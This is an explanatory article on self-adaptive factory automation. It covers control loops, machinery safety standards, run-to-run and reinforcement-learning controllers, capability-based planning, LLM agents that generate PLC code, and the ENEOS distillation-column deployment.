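# Self-adaptive production systems: how AI changes the risks and oversight of factory automation

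## What is a self-adaptive production system, and how does it differ from conventional automation?

A self-adaptive production system is a factory installation that can change its own settings, control policy or structure while it operates, without an engineer programming each change. In most factory automation, an engineer writes a program, a technician loads it into a controller, and the machine repeats it until someone loads another. Safety rules for machinery developed around this arrangement and are still largely based on it.

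### From the valve to the order book

A small cell in a factory might fill bottles with liquid detergent and cap them. A conveyor brings each empty bottle under a nozzle, and a valve opens to fill it, then shuts. At the next station, a capping head screws on a lid. A fence with a door surrounds the moving parts.

The filling station is a control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes every such loop with the same parts. A sensor measures a physical property, a controller compares the measurement with a target (the set point) and computes a command, and an actuator carries out the command. Here the sensor is a flow meter, the actuator is the valve, and the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that runs a machine by repeating a fixed program in short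 cycles. In each cycle the PLC reads its inputs, works through the program and sets its outputs. If the set point is 500 millilitres, the program sends the closing command early, when the meter shows perhaps 492, because the valve takes a moment to close. An engineer found that number by trial when the cell was new.

Other loops run continuously. The pump that holds the supply pipe at constant pressure may well run under proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a standard function of PLCs. If *e* is the gap between the wanted pressure and the measured one, the command to the pump is

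u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·(de/dt)

so the pump responds to the present gap, to the gap accumulated so far and to the speed at which the gap is changing. The three gains, Kp, Ki and Kd, set how strongly it responds to each. The command changes all day long. The formula and the gains stay put, and a good deal of confusion about "adaptive" factories comes from missing that difference. A machine that reacts to its surroundings does not thereby change the rule by which it reacts.

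More computers sit above the loop, and engineers commonly sort them with the Purdue model, which divides industrial networks into numbered levels. The version here comes from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in the US and six other countries. Level 0 holds the field devices, such as the flow meter, the valve and the capping motor, and level 1 holds the PLC. Level 2 supervises one cell or line and includes the screen on which an operator watches fill volumes and changes set points. Level 3 holds the systems for the whole site, such as the manufacturing execution system, which schedules and tracks jobs, and the historian, a database of past process readings. Levels 4 and 5 are the business network, or office IT, where planners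 take in orders and decide how much lemon detergent the plant should bottle next week. Levels 0 to 3 are operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment.

An order becomes more concrete as it moves down through these levels, from a plan to a schedule, then to a recipe, and finally to a handful of set points in the PLC. Loops can also be nested. A supervisory loop might monitor the average fill over ten minutes and shift the set point of the faster loop beneath it. NIST gives cycle times for such loops that range from milliseconds to minutes. This nested correction is still conventional automation, because an engineer wrote the rule for shifting the set point and that rule does not change.

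### Where the cyber-physical factory came from

A plant of this kind is a cyber-physical production system, meaning that its machines, sensors and software form a network in which computation directly steers the physical process. The name comes from the broader term "cyber-physical systems", which Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation coined around 2006, according to *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lee, 2015). *Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lee, 2006), written for a workshop the foundation held in October 2006, defined them as integrations of computation with physical processes, usually with feedback loops through which each affects the other. *From Vision to Reality* (Gill, 2008) used a wider definition that included biological systems controlled by a computational core.

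The idea is older than the name, and Lee traces it to the cybernetics of Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who worked on automatically aiming anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War. Wiener's control logic ran on analogue circuits and mechanical parts, so controlling a physical process by calculation did not require a digital computer.

*Cyber-physical production systems* (Monostori, 2014) traces the manufacturing version to roots that include the "intelligent manufacturing systems" researchers proposed in the 1980s to handle unforeseen problems using incomplete information, and the reconfigurable manufacturing systems of the late 1990s, built from machines and controllers that engineers could rearrange. Monostori describes a production system made of autonomous, cooperating elements that connect with one another as the situation requires, from the single process up to the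 logistics network. He notes that researchers expected such systems to organise, maintain and repair themselves, and that some of these expectations were exaggerated. In his account, PLCs stay close to the process because critical control loops need their performance, while the levels above are decentralised, so the valve in the detergent cell would still take its commands from a PLC.

Lindhout and Reniers (2025) acknowledge in *Recent Cyber-Physical-System developments and their safety & security management risk factors* that there is no generally agreed definition. Their own description of a recent cyber-physical system includes self-adjustment, prediction and learning, but this doesn't fit factories in general, since a production line can be thoroughly networked and still run the same program for ten years. Networking makes self-adaptation easier to add, because the data already reach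 a point where a model could use them and commands can already be sent back to the line.

### Four degrees of change

A fixed program is the baseline, and the detergent cell as described so far has one.

Automatic tuning changes numbers inside the program but not the program itself. For example, detergent thickens when the hall gets cold, so the closing valve lets through a little less and bottles come out underfilled. Tuning software could compare recent bottles with the target and move the cut-off from 492 to 493. *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2025) distinguishes two ways of using AI for this. A model can propose values once, from typical scenarios, after which the machine runs a fixed program again, or the model can keep adjusting the values in real time. In either case the numbers have names and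 units, and an engineer can set limits on them, such as keeping the cut-off between 485 and 498 whatever the tuner computes.

A learned controller replaces the formula itself, typically with a neural network. Engineers may train it on recorded data or by reinforcement learning, in which the controller improves by trial and error against a reward. A large set of weights together turns sensor readings into commands, so there is no cut-off value to inspect. Yusuf and Gaaloul compared conventional and learned versions of eight systems modelled in Simulink, a widely used design tool. They found that the learned versions had on average 25.7 per cent more core functional blocks and 20.5 per cent more connections. All eight systems are simulations, four of them of car functions and the others of a rocket landing, a wind turbine, a steam condenser and a chemical reactor. A block count also measures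 the size of a diagram rather than the chance of an error. For a bottling line, the finding supports the modest conclusion that a learned controller has more parts to check.

An important distinction is whether the model keeps learning once it is in service. A frozen model keeps the same parameters, so the same readings always produce the same command. Under online learning, live data keep updating the parameters, so within days the controller differs slightly from the one engineers tested. A plant can also retrain the model overnight, freeze it and release the new version in the morning. Each version is then fixed, but each release is a software change that a person may or may not have reviewed.

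The last degree is reconfiguration, which changes the line's modules, machines or process steps, or the connections between them. The detergent plant might swap its capping station for one that fits trigger sprays and add a labelling unit after it. Engineers usually plan and carry out these changes. Reconfiguration becomes self-adaptation when software selects the new arrangement and puts it into effect.

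These degrees do not correspond closely to danger, which depends more on what the software can change, and by how much, than on how sophisticated it is. A simple tuner with no upper limit on the speed of the capping head could hurt someone badly, while a neural network that can vary the valve timing by only a few milliseconds can do little worse than spoil detergent.

Many factories that vendors describe as "AI-driven" are not yet self-adaptive. In the uses that CISA lists, machine-learning models mostly predict, classify or recommend. Some modern PLCs run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies. At level 2, models detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert an operator. At level 3, they forecast maintenance needs from the historian's data to support human decisions. Large language models and AI agents appear mainly at levels 4 and 5, in business workflows, using data that staff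 may have exported from the plant network. The use closest to direct control is at level 1, where pre-trained models may help balance loads or maintain a known safe state. The list mixes established uses with potential ones, and CISA wrote it for operators of critical infrastructure, so it does not show how common each use is in factories. Still, nine security agencies had good reason to worry about controllers that rewrite their own policies, and their examples at the end of 2025 did not include one.

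A frozen model that only advises is not a self-adaptive system. When such a model flags the bearing in the capping motor, a technician decides whether to stop the line, so the model's mistakes can affect the machine only through that person's decisions. The model's accuracy can still fall without any change to the model, a problem engineers call drift. For example, if the plant switches to a thicker product, the readings differ more from the training data, and the model becomes less accurate.

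### How engineers show that a machine is safe

Safety work on a conventional machine starts with a risk assessment under ISO 12100, the international standard on general design principles for safe machinery. The IFA, the occupational safety institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes the procedure in its guide to machine controls. The designer first defines the machine's limits. These are the space around it, its service life, and its intended use, including permitted materials, operating modes and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The designer then lists the hazards in every phase of the machine's life, including automatic running, setting up, cleaning and clearing faults. The last three get particular attention because people's hands are then near the moving parts. For each hazard, the designer estimates how severe and how likely the harm could be, assuming no protective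 measures are in place yet.

If the risk is too high, the designer must first try to design the hazard away, then add safeguards, and only then rely on warnings, training and protective equipment. In the detergent cell, design alone can't remove the hazard, because a head too weak to injure a finger is also too weak to drive on a cap. The cell therefore needs a fence, and the fence door needs a safety function.

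A safety function is a function of the machine whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. Here, the safety function stops the capping head when the door opens. A switch detects the opening, safety logic processes the signal, and the drive loses the power to turn. This is also an interlock, a fixed condition that blocks or stops an action whatever the controller commands. Lindhout and Reniers point out that automatic safety devices can respond within milliseconds, too fast for people to intervene, so any human judgment has to come earlier, in the design.

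ISO 13849, the standard on safety-related parts of machine controls, covers how reliable the door function must be. It grades safety functions by performance level, from *a* (lowest) to *e*. The designer finds the required level by asking whether the injury would be serious and irreversible, whether people are exposed often or for long, and whether they could get out of the way. Exposure is frequent if it occurs more than once every 15 minutes. Suppose the capping head can crush a finger beyond healing, operators open the door a few times a shift to clear a jam, and the head moves too fast to dodge. The door function then needs level *d*. The IFA's worked example, a guillotine that cuts stacks of paper, requires level *e* because the operator's hands enter the danger zone in every cycle.

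Each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour, a failure that leaves the function unable to protect anyone:

| Performance level | Probability of a dangerous failure per hour | Matching safety integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 up to 1 in 10,000 | none |
| b | 3 in 1 million up to 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| c | 1 in 1 million up to 3 in 1 million | 1 |
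| d | 1 in 10 million up to 1 in 1 million | 2 |
| e | 1 in 100 million up to 1 in 10 million | 3 |

Level *d* therefore allows, on average, one dangerous failure every 114 to 1,140 years of continuous running. These figures come from the 2015 edition of the standard. ZVEI, the German electrical industry's trade association, gives the same range in its guide *Safety of machinery* (2022), which takes the planned revision into account.

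The right-hand column gives safety integrity levels (SILs), a parallel set of grades from IEC 61508. IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control systems doing their protective job correctly, and it covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems across industries. IEC 62061 applies SILs to machinery, and level *d* matches SIL 2. Machine builders mostly use ISO 13849-1. In a survey that the two standards bodies ran in 2012 and 2013, about 90 per cent of 715 respondents used it.

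To find the level a design achieves, the engineer adds up the failure probabilities of the parts that carry out the function, such as the door switch, the logic and the drive. Better components lower the total, as do a second channel and self-tests that catch faults early. But this calculation covers only random hardware failures. A programming error or a mistaken specification is a *systematic* failure, which is present from the design stage and recurs whenever the same conditions do, so component lifetimes cannot predict it. ISO 13849 deals with such faults by requiring a disciplined process of specification, review and testing, which becomes stricter as the required level rises. The IFA states that good failure figures count for nothing if the designer has neglected this process. A learned controller's mistakes are also systematic, so the reliability of the computer running a neural network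 cannot establish that the network deserves level *d*.

The last step is validation, in which engineers check that the achieved level is at least the required one, then analyse and test the safety function against its written requirements. ZVEI calls that specification the most important document because any error in it carries into every later step. For the door, it would record what triggers the stop, in which operating modes it applies, how quickly the head must halt and what happens if the power fails.

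After a machine goes into service, people change it. Documents need unambiguous version numbers, partly because the person who updates a machine may not be the one who designed it. Under German practice, a machine that predates the EU's machinery law must meet the same requirements as a new one if a modification amounts to an "essential change". The EU Machinery Regulation has a comparable test for "substantial modification".

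### What the approval takes for granted

A sceptic could argue that self-adaptation needs no new safety thinking, because designers already separate a machine's safety-related controls from the much larger part that only runs production. If opening the door cuts power to the capping head, it hardly matters whether the command to move came from an old PLC program or a neural network. Process plants often go further. NIST describes safety instrumented systems that bring a chemical or refinery process to a safe state and operate entirely separately from the ordinary controls, though some newer designs let the two communicate.

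The reply is largely right, and it is why engineers can consider using learned controllers on real machines. Its weakness is that the designer chose those safety functions, and their levels, based on facts about the rest of the machine. Those facts come from three assumptions.

One assumption is that somebody has specified how the machine behaves. In set-up mode, for example, a technician stands inside the fence while the head moves slowly. Under the draft criteria that ZVEI reproduces, a person has enough opportunity to escape a part moving at no more than 250 millimetres a second, and none if it moves faster than 1,000. Where a serious injury is possible and exposure is rare, the safety function must meet level *c* for the slow head and level *d* for the fast one. If tuning software shortens the set-up routine by raising the speed from the slow range to the fast one, the safety function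 becomes one level too weak, although no component has failed and no one has made a mistake in the usual sense. A designer can prevent this by basing the assessment on the highest speed the drive can reach, or by adding a separate function that limits the speed, but only if the designer foresaw that the software would raise it.

The behaviour of the ordinary controls also affects the rating in a less obvious way. ISO 13849 lets a designer lower the required level by one step when a hazardous event is improbable. According to the IFA, the evidence can include the reliability of the standard PLC that runs production, or a good accident record on comparable machines with the same operating and safety concept. Such evidence is hard to find for a controller that keeps revising itself.

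According to Lee, engineers value a written specification because a deterministic model, one with exactly one behaviour for given inputs, defines what "correct" means, so a test can show whether the finished system is fit to ship. A frozen neural network is deterministic in the sense that the same input always yields the same output, but it has no independent statement of which output is right. Online learning removes the determinism too, unless the entire history of the plant's data is counted as part of the input.

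The approval also depends on people knowing the configuration. Suppose that opening the door must stop two drives, and that the switch and the logic each contribute one dangerous failure per 10 million hours, while each drive contributes three. The total is eight per 10 million hours, which is within level *d*. If the line rearranges itself so that a third such drive becomes hazardous to someone at that door, the total rises to eleven and the function drops to level *c*. The total also depends on where the person is standing, because the IFA advises designers to count only the movements that endanger someone at that position. A new layout can therefore change the total at every door in the fence.

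Finally, conventional practice relies on people to make changes and document them. The documentation is easier to automate, since a historian can store every cut-off value a tuner has tried. But when a person makes a change, somebody also has a chance to ask whether the risk assessment still holds. The IFA warns that the details of the original design are often no longer evident during modification, troubleshooting and maintenance, which weakens this check even when people make the changes. An online learner may alter its parameters thousands of times between such chances.

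## How do production systems learn and rearrange themselves?

Software that adapts a factory usually works in a loop, in which it monitors the equipment, analyses whether anything needs to change, plans a change and executes it. Every step draws on a shared store of knowledge, such as a model of the process and a log of past results. Engineers call the loop MAPE-K, after the initials of the four steps and "knowledge". *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) credits IBM with introducing it in 2005.

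The loop is added to a system that already works. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) distinguishes a managed system, which does the job users care about, from a managing system, which adjusts it. In the detergent cell, the managed system is the PLC, flow meter and valve, and the managing system is the software that tunes the valve's cut-off. This software monitors the fill volumes, analyses their average, plans a new cut-off and executes the plan by writing the number to the PLC. Its knowledge consists of the limits an engineer has set and the rule that a bottle gains about one millilitre for each millilitre added to the cut-off.

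*Short-Time Adaption and Reconfiguration of Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (Bitsch and Senjic, 2022) describes a factory version with a separate step for explaining a deviation before deciding how to respond. Possible responses include waiting, adjusting parameters, changing the configuration, and passing the problem to another system. Adjusting parameters keeps the line inside its "flexibility corridor", the range of performance that its current set-up can reach. Response times range from real time to shifts and days, and the time available determines which techniques are possible. A line can simulate its options if it has an hour, but an immediate response requires a rule or model that engineers prepared earlier.

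### Correcting the recipe between runs

Chipmakers have long used a version of this loop. A deposition tool, for example, grows a thin layer on a batch of silicon wafers by following a recipe, a list of settings such as time, temperature and gas flow. An instrument measures the layer's thickness only after the run, so a correction can only help later runs. Correcting the recipe between runs is called run-to-run control, and it is the cornerstone of process control in the industry, according to *The stability and performance of the EWMA and double-EWMA run-to-run controllers*. EWMA stands for exponentially weighted moving average, in which older results count for less and less. Wang, He and Qin, in *Stability analysis and optimal tuning of EWMA controllers*, call EWMA controllers the most common in chipmaking.

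The method assumes that the result *y* depends on the setting *u* along a straight line:

y = bu + a

The gain *b* is the change in the result for each unit of the setting. The offset *a* collects everything else, such as wear and residue in the chamber. Engineers usually estimate the gain beforehand and leave it alone, though Wang and colleagues also analyse the reverse arrangement, in which the offset stays fixed and the software updates the gain. After each run, the software revises its estimate of the offset and computes the setting that should hit the target *T* next time:

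a' = λ(y − bu) + (1 − λ)a

u' = (T − a')/b

Suppose the target is a layer 50 nanometres thick, the gain is 2 nanometres per second, and the estimated offset is 10 nanometres. The tool therefore runs for 20 seconds. The instrument then measures 52 nanometres, which implies an offset of 52 − 2 × 20 = 12. With λ = 0.3, the software weights this new value at 30 per cent, so the offset becomes 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 10 = 10.6. The next run lasts (50 − 10.6)/2 = 19.7 seconds.

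The correction is partial because one reading isn't enough to distinguish a real change from a stray measurement. If the offset has moved to 12, the next layer is 51.4 nanometres thick and the one after that 50.98. The error shrinks by 30 per cent per run and drops below 0.1 nanometres after nine corrections. If the 52 was a stray measurement and the offset is still 10, the next layer is 49.4 nanometres thick, whereas a full correction (λ = 1) would have made it 48.

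Substituting one formula into the other gives u' = u − (λ/b)(y − T). This is the integral term of a PID controller, updated once per batch, so it could arguably be called ordinary feedback. It is a borderline case of self-adaptation because the software keeps an estimate of how the equipment behaves and revises it without an engineer programming the new value.

Each run multiplies the remaining error by 1 − λβ/b, where β is the equipment's true gain. In the example, the corrections settle as long as the true gain is less than 6.7 times the assumed one. If every measurement arrives one run late, that limit falls to 4.3 times. Late measurements are normal because a fab rarely has time to measure one batch before starting the next, and delay combined with an inaccurate model can make the process unstable. If steady wear raises the offset by 0.3 nanometres with every run, the estimate always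 trails the offset, and the layers stay one nanometre too thick. A double-EWMA controller adds a second average to estimate the trend.

Process engineers approve the model, the value of λ and the permitted range of the setting, and the software then corrects every run without human involvement. The range is needed because the formulas accept any number. If someone types 520 instead of 52, the formulas return a deposition time of minus 50.5 seconds.

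### Learning a policy by trial and error

Run-to-run control needs a model simple enough to write on one line, which many processes lack because several valves affect several quantities at once, with a delay. Reinforcement learning uses experience instead of such a model.

Suppose a learning program controls a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. Its state is the current set of sensor readings, such as levels, temperatures and flows. Its actions are the valve movements it can make. After each action it receives a reward, a number that engineers define, perhaps positive for product within specification and negative for wasted steam. Its policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. Opening the steam valve may raise the reward only several minutes later, so the program estimates the total future reward of each action, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ and so on, where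 γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

Learning this way can take too many trials to be practical. Hiroaki Kanokogi, a manager at the Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa, writes in an article for the International Society of Automation that a program can need millions or even billions of trial-and-error cycles to learn a task fully. No operator would accept that on a real plant, so developers usually begin with a simulator. Kanokogi is a co-inventor of Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), an algorithm that Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed in 2018 to learn from far fewer trials. He reports that it reached optimised operation of a simulated vinyl acetate plant with nine sensors and four valves after about 30 trials. He does not say how long a trial lasts, so the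 figure is hard to compare with those for other algorithms, and his employer sells the technology.

The name is easiest to explain from the back. Dynamic policy programming is a way of stopping a learner from changing its mind too fast. Cui (2017), in *Practical Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Complex Robot Systems with High Dimensional States*, describes the problem it addresses: with too few samples, the estimates of future reward are unstable, the policy lurches after them, and learning diverges. The remedy in *Dynamic Policy Programming with Function Approximation* is to subtract a penalty from the estimated value whenever the new policy strays from a baseline, which in FKDPP is the previous policy. The penalty is the relative entropy between the two policies, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, divided by a constant η. In the equations that Miao, Cui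 and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Control with Relative Entropy Regularization*, set out for discrete actions, the best policy under this penalty takes the form

new probability of an action ∝ old probability × exp(η × estimated future reward)

Suppose the valve can open or close by one step, the policy gives each move a 50 per cent probability, and the latest data give an estimated future reward of 1 for opening and 0 for closing. Without the penalty, the learner would switch to opening every time. With η = 1, the probability of opening rises to 73 per cent, then to 88 per cent if the next batch of data gives the same estimates. With η = 0.2, the first update raises it only to 55 per cent. The penalty therefore limits the damage a noisy estimate can do before better data correct it.

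The penalty slows the learning but does not limit the valve, and the policy can still change a lot over many small updates. The formula does not include the pressure in the column, so any physical limit has to come from the list of permitted actions, the reward or a separate interlock.

The "kernel" part of the algorithm estimates rewards for states it has not met by comparing them with recorded ones. Cui used a kernel version without the factorial part to teach a robot hand to unscrew a bottle cap, with 32 quantities describing the state and 625 possible actions. Four valves with five possible moves each also give 625 combinations (5⁴), and a fifth valve would raise that to 3,125. The "factorial" part avoids this growth by assigning the actuators to separate learning programs, called agents. With one agent per valve, each compares only its own five moves, for a total of 20 across four valves.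 *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) combines the same splitting with a kernel calculation that needs less computing, to handle the many units in a whole plant, again in a simulator.

Splitting the problem makes learning harder because the steam valve's agent has to treat the other three agents as part of the plant, and their behaviour changes as they learn. Miao and colleagues call this a moving-target problem, and limiting each agent's updates slows these changes. They also note that FKDPP cannot choose from a continuous range of actions and that its agents do not train on a pooled record of what all of them observed and did. The restriction to discrete actions limits precision, but it lets an engineer read the complete list of moves the controller can make.

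Once a policy works on the simulator, a plant has to decide how to connect it and whether it should keep learning. Yokogawa (2022) describes a cautious sequence in which its engineers train the policy on a simulator built from the plant's design data, then check it against past operating records, including periods when something went wrong. Next they compare its commands with live data and ask veteran operators whether they are satisfied with them. The policy controls real valves only after these checks, with the existing interlocks still in place and a plan for AI malfunctions. The checks don't prove how the policy will behave in conditions they didn't cover. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the company later modified the control model at the ENEOS Materials chemical plant using information from its operation.

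By contrast, the AI that controls the air conditioning at Yokogawa's own semiconductor plant in Komagane, Japan, learned on the real equipment. Kanokogi reports that the team let it experiment on a quiet day during a production outage, and that after about 20 iterations it could run the system well enough for production. It continued to refine its model over the following weeks and months as production volumes and the seasons changed, which makes this a case of online learning in a working factory. The team had deliberately picked an application of modest scale with little potential to hurt anyone. Errors in heating a clean room can ruin a batch of sensors, but the case is a poor guide to what would happen if an AI learned to control a reactor in the same way.

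The consequences also depend on how the policy connects to the plant's controls. Yokogawa distinguishes AI that moves a valve directly, AI that enters set points for an existing control loop, and AI that only suggests set points to an operator. In the last arrangement, a person approves every change. With direct control, people approve the policy before it starts and monitor it afterwards. Kanokogi told Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022) that control-room staff still need to monitor the plant, as they do with PID control. If the policy keeps learning online, however, it may change after people have approved it.

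### Matching machines to the product's steps

Reinforcement learning does not change the line's layout. To change the layout, software needs to know what each machine can do, and in most factories that information is in manuals, drawings and the memories of experienced staff.

Capability-based engineering separates the functions a product requires from the particular machines that provide them (*CRAFT-AI*, 2026), and describes both in a form that software can process. Each machine has a published description of its capabilities, often in an Asset Administration Shell, a standardised digital record for an industrial asset. The product comes with a list of steps, and a planner looks for machines that can perform them.

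Suppose the detergent plant takes an order for bottles with trigger sprays. The steps are to fill the bottle, insert the trigger head, tighten it to 1.5 newton metres and apply a label. Two stations publish the capability "tighten closure". Station A covers 0.5 to 2 newton metres but accepts closures only up to 40 millimetres tall, and the trigger head is 90 millimetres tall. Station B covers 1 to 3 newton metres and accepts closures up to 150 millimetres tall, so it matches the tightening step.

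A program called a planner works out the order of the steps by searching for a sequence that leads from an empty bottle to a closed, labelled one. The problem can be written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a notation that dates from a 1998 competition for such programs. Each action has preconditions and effects. "Tighten" requires a bottle with a head in place and results in a closed bottle. "Fill" requires an open bottle, so the planner can't place it after "tighten". *From Capability Models to Automated Planning* (2026) proposes generating these planning problems automatically from the Asset Administration Shells, so that the planner uses the same descriptions that the machines publish.

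A valid sequence can still perform poorly, so engineers test the plan on a digital twin, a model of the equipment that is continually updated with live data. In Bitsch and Senjic's concept, every permissible configuration has its own twin, and the software simulates how each measure would affect the target figures before choosing one. For the spray bottles, the simulation might show that the filler delivers 45 bottles a minute while station B closes only 30, so the queue between them grows by 15 a minute. The capability descriptions did not reveal this because each station's entry was correct on its own. Slowing the filler might be enough to fix the problem, and would change only a parameter, not the planned layout.

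Such a system can use only the capabilities in the descriptions and, in Bitsch and Senjic's version, only a limited set of configurations that its designers judged feasible. This makes it more predictable than a learned policy, but also dependent on whoever filled in the descriptions. If nobody recorded that station B slips on wet bottle necks, the planner will match it to a wet bottle, and a digital twin built from the same records won't reveal the error. *CRAFT-AI* raises the related concern that a match is a valid solution only if it also respects the compatibility, prerequisites and working conditions of the chosen skills.

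Computing a plan may take seconds, and sending bottles down a different branch of an existing conveyor may take hardly longer. But moving a station takes people, tools and probably a shift. That physical work gives someone a chance to object, which rerouting by software does not. *CRAFT-AI* keeps a person in the matching process by design. Bitsch and Senjic allow for software that either proposes the change or makes it.

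### Language models that plan or write the program

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code. It becomes an agent when it is connected to tools, so that its output triggers searches, simulations or commands. Industry has far less experience with these agents than with run-to-run control. In *A Review of Applied Artificial Intelligence in Manufacturing*, Varela, Putnik and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 studies and found that newer methods, including reinforcement learning and LLMs, are still used mostly in experiments, hybrid systems and decision support. In the newest designs, the model either selects actions that engineers have already defined or writes the control program itself.

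Xia (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, describes a three-layer system in which an LLM selects from available services. The physical equipment is at the bottom and the LLM is at the top, with a digital twin between them. The twin describes the plant's current state in a form the model can process and provides the services, such as starting a conveyor. The model's output must fit a fixed format before the system acts on it. Xia concludes that this works only with precise digital descriptions and that safety-critical conditions still call for human intervention.

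Such flexibility would be most useful during a fault, because engineers can't write a rule for every combination of failures. *From Detection to Action* (2026) divides an operator's response among several agents. If the detergent plant's supply pump begins to fail, one agent might propose switching to the standby pump and slowing the filler. The digital twin simulates the proposal. If the result breaks a constraint, the system sends the model the reason, asks for a new proposal, and repeats the cycle. If it finds no acceptable plan within a set time, a safety fallback takes control. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) applies the same cycle of checking and asking again to high-level plans and to control actions, with a separate agent for each. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) places the agents at the supervisory level, with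 a defined set of admissible actions. The fast control loops below them keep running while the model works, because valves need adjusting sooner than the model can respond.

Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture*, tested an advisory system for machining titanium rotor blades. One agent interprets the request, another can calculate only by calling fixed analysis tools, and a third retrieves machining knowledge. A critic agent then checks that the proposal is physically plausible, stays within safety bounds and gives a source for every figure. It can send the work back or refer the case to a person, and a person must approve any proposal that passes. In a test of multi-step tool use, the system completed up to 87.5 percentage points more tasks than a single model with the same tools. Using data from 16 blades, it also proposed tool-path corrections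 that cut the predicted surface error over most of the blade from hundredths of an inch to about a thousandth. These predictions come from a simulation, so the study supports using the simulation to screen corrections before machining but does not yet show that they produce better blades.

A model has much wider scope when it writes the program itself. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes an assistant, built at the German research organisation Fraunhofer, that writes PLC code for a demonstration plant that sorts coloured metal discs. The assistant has four levels of access: giving advice, writing code, compiling it, and loading it onto the PLC. The engineer starts the compilation and confirms each deployment. An engineer can type a new sequence of discs into the chat, and the plant then runs it. The assistant had the list of input and output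 signals, but the developers found that they also had to explain where the magazines stood and which way the belt ran. They have not yet measured how often the code is correct. Successful compilation is weak evidence of correctness because it shows only that the PLC can run the program.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *PLCWorld*. They wrote 100 control tasks based on relations found in 2,201 industrial project files, and ran each generated program against a simulated plant. In every PLC cycle, the program's outputs moved the simulated devices, and the new positions determined the next sensor readings. Varying the starting positions and response times produced 473 test cases. To check the scoring, the team wrote 542 deliberately faulty programs, and the evaluator caught every one.

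The simulated plant matters because code can issue commands in the right order and still fail. For example, a program commands a gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and raises the lift. If the gripper closes more slowly than usual, though still within its specification, the lift goes up without the workpiece. Correct code would wait for the sensor that confirms the grip.

GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from spring 2026, succeeded in 84 per cent of cases on both easy tasks, which involve one basic function, and medium tasks, where the functions of a single job depend on one another. On hard tasks, in which independent jobs share equipment, it succeeded in 25 per cent. It also breached a safety constraint, such as a ban on conflicting commands, in 65 per cent of the hard motion-control runs. Kim and colleagues ran a basic check of each program's format and signals before the simulation, but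 37 per cent of the GPT-5.5 cases that passed it still failed the task or broke a constraint. The model had one attempt at each program, without tools or feedback, so the scores are a lower bound on what an agent with a simulator could do, and newer models may well do better.

Kim and colleagues found that adding verification did not consistently improve how the plant behaved. They adapted four published systems that check or revise the code before submitting it, all using GPT-5.5. One system generated both a program and the properties for checking it. The program passed the check, then stopped permanently in front of a receiving device. It required the receiver to confirm that it had the workpiece before the gripper let go, but the receiver could only confirm after the release. The check missed this error because the properties included the same requirement.

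An independently built digital twin can catch this kind of error, because the simulated workpiece doesn't move. The twin can still be wrong about the real plant. PLCWorld's simulator does not model contact forces, and its makers have not compared its responses with measurements from physical equipment. They recommend an independent engineering review and tests on the specific machine before anyone loads generated code onto it.

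## What has happened in plants that let AI control production?

ENEOS Materials, a synthetic rubber maker, has run a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, under a learned controller since 2022, and has described the experience in more detail than most companies do. The earliest accounts of the project name JSR, the Japanese company that owned the business until April 2022.

### Two valves at Yokkaichi

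The column separates butadiene, a raw material for the rubber, from other hydrocarbons that boil at nearly the same temperature. The liquid in the column has to stay near a set level to maintain product quality. The column should also use as much waste heat as possible, because this reduces the need for steam. These aims conflict, and rain or snow can upset the balance by suddenly changing the air temperature. The plant's engineers had tried to automate the two valves involved with the ordinary control system and with advanced process control (APC), which uses a model of the process to compute set points for lower-level control loops. Neither worked well enough, so operators adjusted the valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

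That is why the company chose this column. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (Control Global, 2026) reports that Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, told Yokogawa's 2026 user conference that the company did not want to replace PID or APC where they already worked. The alternative to the AI was therefore tedious manual work, because conventional automation had not solved the problem. The AI's success there is weak evidence that it would beat a well-tuned control loop elsewhere.

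The project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. Yokogawa trained its FKDPP algorithm on a simulator, and engineers then reviewed the resulting policy. If they could not explain its behaviour, or the energy saving was unclear, they sent it back for more training. For about six months after that, the AI only proposed valve settings. Operators reviewed the proposals and typed the ones they accepted into the distributed control system (DCS), the network of controllers that runs the plant. Sakura said that this long review reduced the risk and helped operators understand and trust the model. It also showed how the real column responded to the AI's proposals, but only to those that operators had accepted.

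The AI set both valves itself from 17 January to 21 February 2022, a run of 35 days (840 hours), with no manual takeover and no off-specification product. The run was too short to learn much about rare failures. Sakura described the model as "never the only safety barrier". Rule-based limits restricted what the AI could do, the existing DCS alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could stop the AI and return to conventional operation.

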